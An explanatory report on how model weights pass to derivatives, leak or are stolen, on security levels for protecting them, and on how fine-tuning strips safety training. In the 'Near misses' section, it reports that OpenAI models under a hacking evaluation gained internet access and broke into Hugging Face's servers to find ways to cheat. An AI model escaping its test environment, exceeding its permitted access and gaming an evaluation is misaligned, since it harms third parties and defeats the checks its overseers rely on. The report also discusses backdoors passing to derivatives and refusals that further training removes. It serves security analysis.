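Wei and colleagues found that 299,490 models, or 43.7% of their network of recorded parents and derivatives, belong to one connected group. These models don't necessarily share flaws, because the group includes models that developers trained separately, such as Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B. A single model with two parents can connect two families, as Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B does with a Google image model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

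No published study seems to have traced a single security flaw from a parent model through its public derivatives. The best-documented shared weakness is benchmark contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining text included MATH-500 problems, which probably inflated the gains of several research groups that built on the model. Further training can even strengthen an inherited trait. For example, training the same model with random rewards made it write Python code more often.

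How far a flaw in the parent model spreads would depend on what people do to the model. Quantised copies and format conversions involve no new training, so they should keep almost all of the flaw. The Japanese derivatives and the planted backdoors suggest that models with further training can keep anything from no trace of the original behaviour to most of it. Correcting the parent would not repair any of these models, because each has its own copy of the weights. Their developers would have to find out that their models were affected and then rebuild them.

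### How to identify a parent

Tags that declare a model's parent are the easiest evidence of origin to use, but also the easiest to falsify or leave out. Wei and colleagues found no usable parent for most models, even after searching three other fields in each model's description.

Comparing the two weight files directly can give much stronger evidence. Two models trained separately from random numbers have unrelated weights, even if they behave alike. A merged adapter leaves an especially clear trace. Subtracting the parent's weights from the derivative's leaves the adapter's correction, BA, in which every row is a combination of the same few rows of A, apart from rounding. Unrelated models would not produce this pattern. Full fine-tuning leaves no such simple trace, and repeated rounds of it weaken the resemblance to the parent.

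Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, combine weights with behaviour. Their method first computes a third set of weights to represent what changed between the suspected parent and child:

changed = initial + parent − child

"Initial" means the parent's weights before its own training. If a weight was 0.10 initially, 0.50 in the parent and 0.45 in the child, the third model gets 0.15. The method then gives all three models the same test inputs and turns their responses into lists of numbers. If the child descends from the parent, a small network should be able to combine the child's list with the third model's to approximate the parent's. The score measures how similar the combined list is to the parent's.

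| Relation to the child | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Parent | 0.83–0.88 |
| Grandparent | 0.54–0.57 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.39–0.45 |
| Unrelated | 0–0.20 |

These scores come from small image classifiers whose ancestry Shang and colleagues controlled. In this family, a threshold of 0.3 separates related models from unrelated ones, and 0.7 picks out direct parents. The 0.3 threshold could miss some grandparents in a second family of image models, where their scores started at about 0.2. Shang and colleagues therefore recommend learning a separate threshold for each family from known parents and children when accuracy matters.

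The method reportedly works reliably on language models too, using five answers to each test question. It compares answers instead of internal signals because a derivative may split text into tokens differently from its parent. It still needs both weight files and the parent's initial weights, which developers rarely publish. It is therefore more useful to an owner who can prove what they trained than to an outsider who suspects a link.

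Outsiders usually can't obtain a commercial model's weights, so they have to trace its origin from its behaviour. Asking the model what it is based on is a poor test. *R1dacted* describes one of DeepSeek's distilled models whose output identifies it as DeepSeek-R1, although its weights come from Qwen or Llama. Two models may also give similar answers because one was trained on the other's output, rather than built from its weights.

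### Cursor's undisclosed parent

Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but did not mention Kimi when it launched the model in March 2026. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, within hours a developer known as Fynn inspected the traffic between Cursor's program and its servers and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Because Cursor had left the parent's name in the label, no statistical test was needed to trace the model's origin.

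Cursor soon confirmed the link, eWeek reported on March 23 in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge, ability to predict Cursor's own code, and running cost.

Moonshot said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Authorised access does not settle whether Cursor met the licence's attribution terms.

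Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. That share does not measure how much of Kimi's behaviour remains. Cursor trained mainly on code, which may have left Kimi's responses on other subjects largely as they were. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5's open weights.

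New labels can obscure a derived model's origin even when its parent is publicly known. Ito and Takaguchi found that some Japanese models built on Chinese parents were registered as "domestic base models" in projects backed by Japan's industry ministry, although their developers had named the parents.

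## How weights leave a developer without permission

Weights leak when they spread beyond the people their developer allowed to hold them. Cursor's use of Kimi's weights was not a leak because Cursor had permission, even though it did not name the model at first. Most documented leaks began with someone who already had a copy, or with files that seem to have gone online too early. Intruders have also taken weights from smaller companies. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of a leading closed model such as Claude or GPT.

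### Recipients who pass a copy on

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan the same day. The model came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark and used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, so people guessed, correctly, that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The leaked model was a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 for a few customers.

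Mensch apparently suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its article. Someone had already made an unquantised version. Converting a file back to more bits per weight makes the model easier to fine-tune, although it cannot restore the precision that rounding removed.

A developer can put a different watermark in each customer's copy so that a leaked file can be traced to that customer, which may deter sharing. Mensch did not say whether Mistral's watermark had identified the customer. Hosting the model prevents such leaks more reliably, because customers receive only the model's answers and have no file to pass on.

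The image generator Stable Diffusion may have leaked in a similar way. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a first stage in which only researchers who had obtained access could download the weights. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, the model reportedly appeared on 4chan before its public release in August 2022. A researcher with access seems the most likely source, but the entry does not identify who posted it. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta's LLaMA reached 4chan in 2023, a week after Meta had offered it to approved researchers.

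### Early uploads

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as an open-weight model on July 23, 2024 (Epoch AI, *Llama 3.1-405B*), but copies were circulating on 4chan about a day earlier. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* traces the leak to a Hugging Face repository and gives the size as almost 820 GB. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* gives 763.84 GB, which is the same size if measured in binary gigabytes (763.84 × 1.074 = 820). At 2 bytes each, 405 billion weights take up 810 GB, so the leaked files were probably a complete 16-bit copy.

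The cause is less certain. GenAI360 puts the word "accidentally" in quotation marks, NewBeeNLP places the repository on GitHub instead of Hugging Face, and Meta does not seem to have publicly explained what happened.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a weaker example of a weight leak. Shortly before its release in August 2025, developers shared screenshots of Hugging Face pages for models called gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The accounts behind the pages included OpenAI staff, and the pages soon disappeared, according to Tao Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*. The screenshots do not show that anyone downloaded the weights, so perhaps only news of the release leaked.

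Neither company lost much, because both were about to publish the weights anyway. An early upload matters more if the developer still plans to change the model's safety training or might decide not to release it. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the repository private by default, requiring a second person to approve making it public, and uploading the weight files last.

### Insiders

An insider is an employee or contractor whose job gives them access to the developer's systems. No publicly documented leak of a major language model seems to have come from the developer's staff, and the employee who leaked miqu worked for one of the developer's customers.

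A recent criminal case shows why companies still worry about insiders. On October 9, 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported that month. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. Most researchers need to run a model, send it test questions or train it further, and they can do all of this through software that doesn't give them a copy of the weights.

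### Outside intruders

NovelAI, an American service for writing stories and generating images, suffered a breach on October 6, 2022, three days after it launched its image generator. Its owner, Anlatan, later sent GitHub a takedown notice about pages that linked to the leaked software. Anlatan complained that it had caught the same user distributing "our model and development code" for the second time, so takedown requests had evidently not stopped the sharing.

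NovelAI has since published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use. That model was probably among those leaked, because the image service was only days old when the breach happened.

A more recent breach shows that weights can also leave through a company that hosts them. Fireworks AI runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, including Cursor. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. At first it found no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). On October 23, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. The next day, the attackers used the provider to reach those machines and run their own work on them (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

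On November 9, Fireworks told customers that a limited set of accounts had lost "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links these losses to the first breach. "Incomplete" could mean part of a weight file, which is of little use without the rest, or a checkpoint from an unfinished training run, which is a working model. 林 describes the weights as incomplete, while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, calls them unfinished. None of these reports identifies the customers whose models the intruders reached.

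The intruders may not have been looking for weights. 杨 describes the attack as "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI services and resell it while the victim pays for the computing. Google's security researchers reported that this can cost a victim more than $100,000 a day.

Fireworks replaced the compromised credentials, removed unnecessary privileges, isolated the affected systems and tightened access to storage. It also suspended some self-service dataset uploads and downloads, and moved some training jobs to a better-protected environment. These measures make another theft less likely, but customers still depend on their host's suppliers, and the second breach began at a company that many of them had probably never dealt with.

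#### Near misses

In July 2026, an intrusion at Hugging Face reached internal datasets and credentials. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Tampering could have done more damage than theft, because most weights on the site are already public and an altered parent model could pass hidden behaviour to its derivatives.

The intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI says the models gained internet access during ExploitGym, an evaluation of their hacking skills, then broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for information that would help them cheat. One of them was an internal prototype. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it and withdrawn researchers' access to it. OpenAI took these steps because of the model's behavior, but they also make the prototype's weights harder to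 steal.

The lack of confirmed thefts doesn't prove that none have happened. In 2023, a hacker got into an OpenAI employee forum and read internal secrets. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and the breach became widely known only when the New York Times reported it, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*. Nothing suggests that the hacker reached any weights. But a company that didn't disclose this breach might not disclose a theft of weights either, unless the law required it to. A company can also fail to notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

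### Flaws in the software that runs a model

A model must be loaded into a server's memory to answer requests, so a flaw in the server software can expose the weights even if the stored file is well protected. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), an entry in a public list of security flaws, describes such a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. If the operator had not set up API keys, which work like passwords for programs, a remote attacker could copy all the weights. The entry rates the flaw's severity as high (7.5 out of 10) and lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. It does not report any thefts.

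Many SGLang users run unmodified open-weight models, which an attacker would gain nothing by stealing. The flaw is more serious for a company that has fine-tuned a model on private data, because its weights are not available elsewhere and may reveal some of that data. The entry describes the exposure only for servers without keys, so requiring keys should prevent it. Operators should also keep model servers off the public internet and install security updates promptly.

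### Incidents that people mistake for weight leaks

A weight leak gives someone outside the developer's control a file they can run and retrain. Many incidents that news reports call leaks or thefts do not give anyone such a file.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because the model could find security flaws. A small group on the chat service Discord reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Despite the word "leaked" in its headline, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people using the model on a system they did not control. They could send it requests but not retrain it, and whoever ran the system could cut them off.

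David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random group could get in, China must already have done so. He was guessing from how easily the group gained access, and his claim concerns use of the model rather than possession of its weights.

Leaked source code is also often confused with leaked weights. In March 2026, a packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Claude Code sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. Competitors can learn from its code how the tool works and what Anthropic is planning, but the code does not contain the model.

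The "theft" in the title of the OECD page refers to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using large networks of accounts to collect Claude's answers for this purpose. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation copies no weights, so better protection of the weight file does not prevent it. Developers have to watch for suspicious accounts and limit how much each customer can collect.

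An intruder can also get into a company's systems without reaching its models. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details but said it did not expose weights, source code or conversations, eSecurity Planet reported that month.

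### RAND's five security levels

How much protection the weights need depends on who might try to steal them. Nevo and colleagues divide attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and define a security level for each. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching group and in the groups below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one attack |
|---|---|---|
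| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

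The criminals who broke into Fireworks probably belong to the third group. The step from level 3 to level 4 is especially hard, because a state can intercept communications, recruit employees and protect its hackers from prosecution. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require government help.

Developers' public statements are hard to place on this scale. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stronger security standard, ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company, which puts it close to level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends level 2 for several dangerous capabilities, and level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Both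 statements are well over a year old, and they set out goals rather than show how well either company's defences would hold up against a real attack.

### Why limits on outgoing traffic help

Large weight files take a long time to move over a slow connection. The minimum time in seconds is the file's size in bytes, multiplied by 8 to convert it to bits, divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. For a file of 1 terabyte (10¹² bytes) at 1 gigabit per second, that is

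8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days.

| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large model | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 820 GB | 1.8 hours | 7.6 days |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | 8.7 minutes | 14 hours |
| An adapter for GPT-3 | 35 MB | 0.3 seconds | 28 seconds |

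If a limit on outbound data stretches the theft of a model's weights from two hours to nine days, the security team has time to notice the unusual traffic and cut the connection. A two-hour theft could be over before anyone looks at the alarm. Anthropic included limits of this kind in its 2025 security standard.

A developer can limit the data leaving the servers that hold the weights quite tightly and still serve many users, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4,000 characters, or 4 kilobytes of plain text. A connection of 10 megabits per second carries 1.25 megabytes per second, enough for about 300 such answers.

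The table assumes the thief sends the file at full size. Compression can shrink weights to a sixteenth of their size or less with little loss of quality, if the recipient accepts slow decompression. One terabyte then becomes 62.5 GB, which takes about 14 hours to send at 10 megabits per second instead of 9 days. A developer should therefore set the limit according to the smallest useful copy of the model, and apply it to total traffic over every route out of the data centre. Even then, a limit does little to protect small models and adapters, and it would not have stopped the miqu leak, because Mistral had already given the customer a copy.

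## What the LLaMA leak changed, and how a leak differs from a release

The leak of Meta's LLaMA is the best-documented language model leak, partly because Meta had publicly said who was allowed to have the model. The leak gave the files to people Meta had not approved. It's harder to tell how much of the work built on LLaMA in spring 2023 depended on the leak, because approved researchers already had the same files.

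### From restricted access to Llama 2

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta offered it under a noncommercial research licence to universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories, and said it would judge each application separately (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Successful applicants received the weight files rather than access to a copy on Meta's servers.

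On March 3, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. The next day, a user who had finished the download reported running the smallest model in about 22 GB of graphics memory (gHacks, *Brace for impact*).

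Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, reports that Meta also said it would keep sharing its research openly.

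Meta tried to limit the spread. In a copyright notice dated March 20, it asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl (Meta, 2023). Meta's agent said that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. Hugging Face also flagged pages after complaints from Meta. But the torrent was already 17 days old at the date of the GitHub notice, and removing a page that links to a torrent doesn't remove the copies people already have.

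On June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two senior members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread and had apparently done no meaningful risk assessment. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to stop them passing the files on, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead.

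The letter reported little misuse up to that point. It mentioned people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot that had given wrong answers. It also said that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. But LLaMA was a base model that hadn't been trained to refuse requests, and approved researchers had received the same model, so this complaint is more about Meta's choice of what to share than about the leak.

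Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. In July, Meta released Llama 2, this time as a public download under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Lambert (2026) lists it in *Open Language Models* as the next major open-weight model after LLaMA.

Meta released Llama 2 openly after LLaMA leaked, and the leak may have made restricted access look pointless to the company. That order doesn't show that the leak caused the open release, though, and Meta had reasons to release Llama 2 openly regardless. Meta told Vice that it had shared earlier language models with researchers in the same way as LLaMA, and the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

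### Which projects needed the leaked files

Alpaca, the Stanford chatbot in the senators' letter, probably did not need the leak. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. The examples cost less than $500, and training took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the students involved, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 won 89.

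Taori and colleagues do not say how they got LLaMA, but Meta had invited university researchers to apply for access. They also treated Meta's licence as binding. They limited Alpaca to academic research, and Stanford Alpaca, the project's code page, made publication of the weights conditional on Meta's permission. This is consistent with their having an authorised copy but doesn't prove it. The senators wrote that Stanford took down Alpaca's demonstration because of incorrect and troubling answers. Taori and colleagues cite hosting costs and weak content filters, and say the demonstration had mostly served its purpose.

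The team later published only the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, according to the European Open Source AI Index. If a weight was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.47 in Alpaca, the published file contained −0.03. Running Alpaca required adding these differences to the original LLaMA weights, which in principle limited Alpaca to the group Meta had approved. But a leaked copy of LLaMA worked just as well, so the leak probably gave Alpaca many more users, even if it played no part in Alpaca's creation.

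Willison (2023) identifies Vicuna, another chatbot from the spring of 2023, as a LLaMA derivative. There seems to be no public account of which copy of LLaMA its makers started from, so it can't be counted as a product of the leak.

The third well-known project, llama.cpp, is a program that runs LLaMA on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov published it about a week after the leak. It contains no weights, and its instructions told users to obtain the originals themselves (llama.cpp, 2023). Willison's note from the same week, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, mentions getting them through Meta's application form or a torrent link someone had posted on GitHub. The full set was a 240 GB download.

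The program llama.cpp collected 19,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in about a month. Such rapid growth would have been much less likely if only approved researchers had had the weights, because Meta's terms excluded most hobbyists. But a developer with an authorised copy could have written the program, and some of its early users had applied to Meta in the normal way. Justine (2023), a contributor, recalls that many people signed up and then had trouble running LLaMA on their own machines.

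The leak therefore mattered mainly because it changed who could take part. An open release can have the same effect on a larger scale. In comments filed with the US Copyright Office, Meta (2024) reported that people downloaded its Llama 3 models more than 1.2 million times within a week of release and shared over 600 derivatives on Hugging Face.

### A leak and a release compared

Once many people have the weights file, it hardly matters to them whether the developer intended it to spread. A leak differs from a release mostly in what happens before the file spreads and in whether the developer can still reach the people who have it.

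| | Authorised release | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The developer chooses the date and can postpone it | Whoever takes or posts the file chooses, and the developer may find out later |
| Testing beforehand | The developer can finish testing and change the model first | Testing may be unfinished |
| Documentation | Usually a model card and instructions | Sometimes only the files |
| Licence | The developer grants rights and sets conditions | Unauthorised holders receive no rights |
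| Who obtains the file first | The public, including researchers and security teams | The person who took it, who may keep it private or sell it |
| Correction | The developer can publish a better version and tell users about it, but old copies remain | The developer has no list of holders to tell, and publishing a corrected version would mean releasing the model |
| Withdrawal | The developer can delete its own page but not other people's copies | The developer can ask websites to remove copies but cannot reach private ones |

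The LLaMA leak had some features of a release. Meta had already published a paper, a model card and a licence, so unauthorised users knew what they had and how to run it. A model taken from a company's internal servers might come with none of these.

Control over timing lets a developer test a model's safety before releasing its weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing after finding that the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying how openly a developer shares a model to the model's demonstrated safety, which would make such decisions routine. A leak removes the developer's control over timing, even if the developer would eventually have released the model.

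Neither a leak nor a release can be undone. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that this is why traditional safeguards often fail for open weights. A developer can still cut off access to a hosted model. Masnick and Gellis (2026) describe how Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, after the US government imposed export controls on them. The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's restrictions. If the weights had been on other people's computers, Anthropic could not have cut those people off.

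A secret theft gives the model to fewer people than a public leak like LLaMA's, perhaps only one government or criminal group, but everyone else may keep assuming that nobody outside the developer has it. After a public leak, security teams at least know which model to prepare for, and researchers can study it.

### Why an internal version can be worse to lose

A developer usually has several versions of a model: the base model, checkpoints from different stages of training, and versions available only to testers or selected customers. A leak of one of these can be worse than a leak of the version the public uses.

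The internal version may have no trained refusals. A thief could also remove refusals from the public version by training it further, so having the internal version mainly saves time and takes less skill. Adding missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals. For example, OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the pretraining text of gpt-oss. If a developer also had an unfiltered version of such a model, its weights would contain the knowledge the filter was meant to keep out.

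Internal versions can also have faults the developer has found but not yet corrected. One example is the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face during a test.

A model that the public can use may have safeguards outside its weights. Anthropic limited Mythos to vetted organisations but offered Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request as potentially harmful, they passed it to a weaker model. That switch happens outside Fable 5's weights, so it would not apply to someone who stole them. The two models could therefore differ less if their weights were stolen than they do in authorised use.

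Unfinished models aren't always more dangerous, though. An early checkpoint may be less capable than the final model, and a base model is awkward to use. Willison could not find a prompt that made LLaMA summarise a text, because it had no training in following instructions. The worst version to leak would be one that has its full abilities and follows instructions, but has not yet had safety training.

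### What still limits someone with the file

Running a model takes suitable hardware, software that can load it, and some skill, and using a leaked copy also carries legal risk. For a small model, most of these obstacles are low. Willison's laptop ran the 7-billion-weight LLaMA after llama.cpp had reduced the file from 13 GB to 3.9 GB. Willison reports in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that within days someone had it running on an old Pixel 5 phone, though slowly, at one second per token.

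A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 GB at 16 bits per weight and 500 GB at 4 bits. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so storing the weights alone requires at least 25 chips at 16 bits and 7 at 4 bits.

| | 7 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| File at 16 bits per weight | 14 GB | 2,000 GB |
| File at 4 bits per weight | 3.5 GB | 500 GB |
| Hardware to run it | A laptop | At least 7 H100 chips at 4 bits, plus memory for the text it is processing |
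| Software | One program on one computer | Software that splits the model across many chips |
| Skill | Following written instructions | Experience with running large models on several chips |
| Further training | Eight chips for three hours in Alpaca's case | Usually a large cluster |
| Chance of discovery | Low for private use at home | Higher, because most users would have to rent chips from a company |

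A workstation with enough ordinary memory can also run a trillion-weight model, but much more slowly.

The largest closed models may be bigger still. In April 2026, Lambert guessed in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion weights and need about 100 H100s, costing around $10,000 a day. Lambert warned readers not to take these figures as fact, but the arithmetic is sound. At one byte each, 8 trillion weights would fill the memory of exactly 100 H100s, and the price is about $4.17 per chip per hour.

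This would stop most individuals, but not a well-funded criminal group. RAND's third group of attackers can spend up to $1 million on one operation, enough for 100 days at Lambert's rate. A week would cost $70,000.

Software is a less certain obstacle. Gerganov could write llama.cpp quickly because Meta had published the code that defines LLaMA's structure. A thief who took only the weights of a closed model would have to work out or steal its structure too. Lambert adds that a model like Mythos depends on a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. Needing a harness may not delay a capable attacker for long, since harnesses for other models are widely available. Anthropic had also accidentally exposed the code of its own harness, Claude Code, about a week before Lambert's article.

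Legal risk mostly deters people who have something to lose. A company that built a product on leaked weights would have no licence to show its customers, and the developer could sue it or ask websites to remove the product. An anonymous fraudster has much less to fear, especially if the model is small enough to run at home, which leaves few traces. Someone who rents a hundred chips to run a larger model has an account and payment records with the cloud company.

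### What would a leak of Claude Mythos have done?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, several people warned about what would happen if others got hold of such a model. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of these warnings. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos, because attackers would have previously unknown ways into almost all software.

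Lambert considers the first two statements exaggerated and the third more reasonable. But Anthropic's sentence was about similar abilities spreading over time, and only Wiblin's was directly about Mythos falling into the wrong hands. Part of Lambert's complaint is the impression such language gave the public and the federal government.

On June 13, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, it performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted searches for software flaws. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded from this kind of progress that restricting Mythos no longer mattered much. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, likewise urged people to stop concentrating on denying attackers access to the best models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

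Lambert made the strongest version of the claim in an October 6 post on Interconnects (2026). Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and that little had visibly changed in the month or more since GLM-5.3's release, and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. Lambert expected more security incidents and agreed that a leak would be bad for society, but thought it would look more like an acceleration than a step change in risk.

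But GLM-5.3 is an imperfect stand-in for a leaked Mythos, because it appeared about four months after Anthropic began giving Mythos to selected companies so they could find and fix flaws in their software. A leak in April would have given attackers the model before most of that work was done. The lack of visible damage after one month is also weak evidence, because victims can take longer to discover an intrusion.

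Not everyone agrees that open models had caught up. In August, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reported that the industry expected them to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, which implies that they did not have them yet. If GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos, its uneventful first month shows less about the effects Mythos would have had.

The difference in size supports Lambert. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, so it presumably also has 744 billion weights. At one byte per weight, they fit on about 10 H100s. If Lambert's guess about Mythos is right, a leaked copy would have needed ten times as many chips, so fewer attackers could have used it than can use GLM-5.3.

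Within two weeks of Lambert's post, several serious software flaws became public, and some people began calling the month "Black October". In *The Hackening*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the events as a sign that the internet was becoming much more hostile and advised readers to make basic preparations. The most serious flaw was in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The people who found it used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, and tried to get a fix out before announcing the flaw. The episode is good evidence that AI can find dangerous flaws, but it doesn't show what attackers would do with a leaked model.

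Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. Lambert acknowledges that this could have serious consequences, but notes that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site and that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

On October 30, Lambert largely stood by the earlier post but was "nervous about it", and wrote that it should have defined "fine". Lambert now expects companies to have to spend heavily to change how they work with software, and gives more credit to the AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. Lambert thinks "fine" is still the right word for readers who already expected a difficult transition, but that it understates the trouble ahead for others.

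This narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because neither Lambert nor the people Lambert criticises said how many extra attacks, or how much damage, would count as a disaster rather than an acceleration. A leak in April could have brought several months of attacks forward to a time when far fewer systems had been repaired, and both descriptions might then have seemed accurate.

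## How safety training is lost when a model is modified

A base model has no trained refusals to lose. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of post-training by comparing published versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 from different training stages. They sent each version harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set, and another model judged whether the final answers gave real help. The base model helped with 39.0% of the requests, the finished instruction-following version with 3.9% and the finished reasoning version with 7.6%.

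The base model helped with well below 100% of the harmful requests, probably because it often continues a request instead of answering it. Further training can make its knowledge easier to use for harm. The Allen Institute also released versions of Olmo 3 made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The version trained on general tasks helped with 55.7% of the harmful requests, and the version trained to follow precise instructions helped with 10.3%.

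### Why refusals can disappear while abilities remain

Safety training changes comparatively little in a model. Research cited by Latif and colleagues found that its effect can be concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't help with that" will usually go on to refuse. If later training makes a different opening more likely, the model can complete the answer using everything it has already learned.

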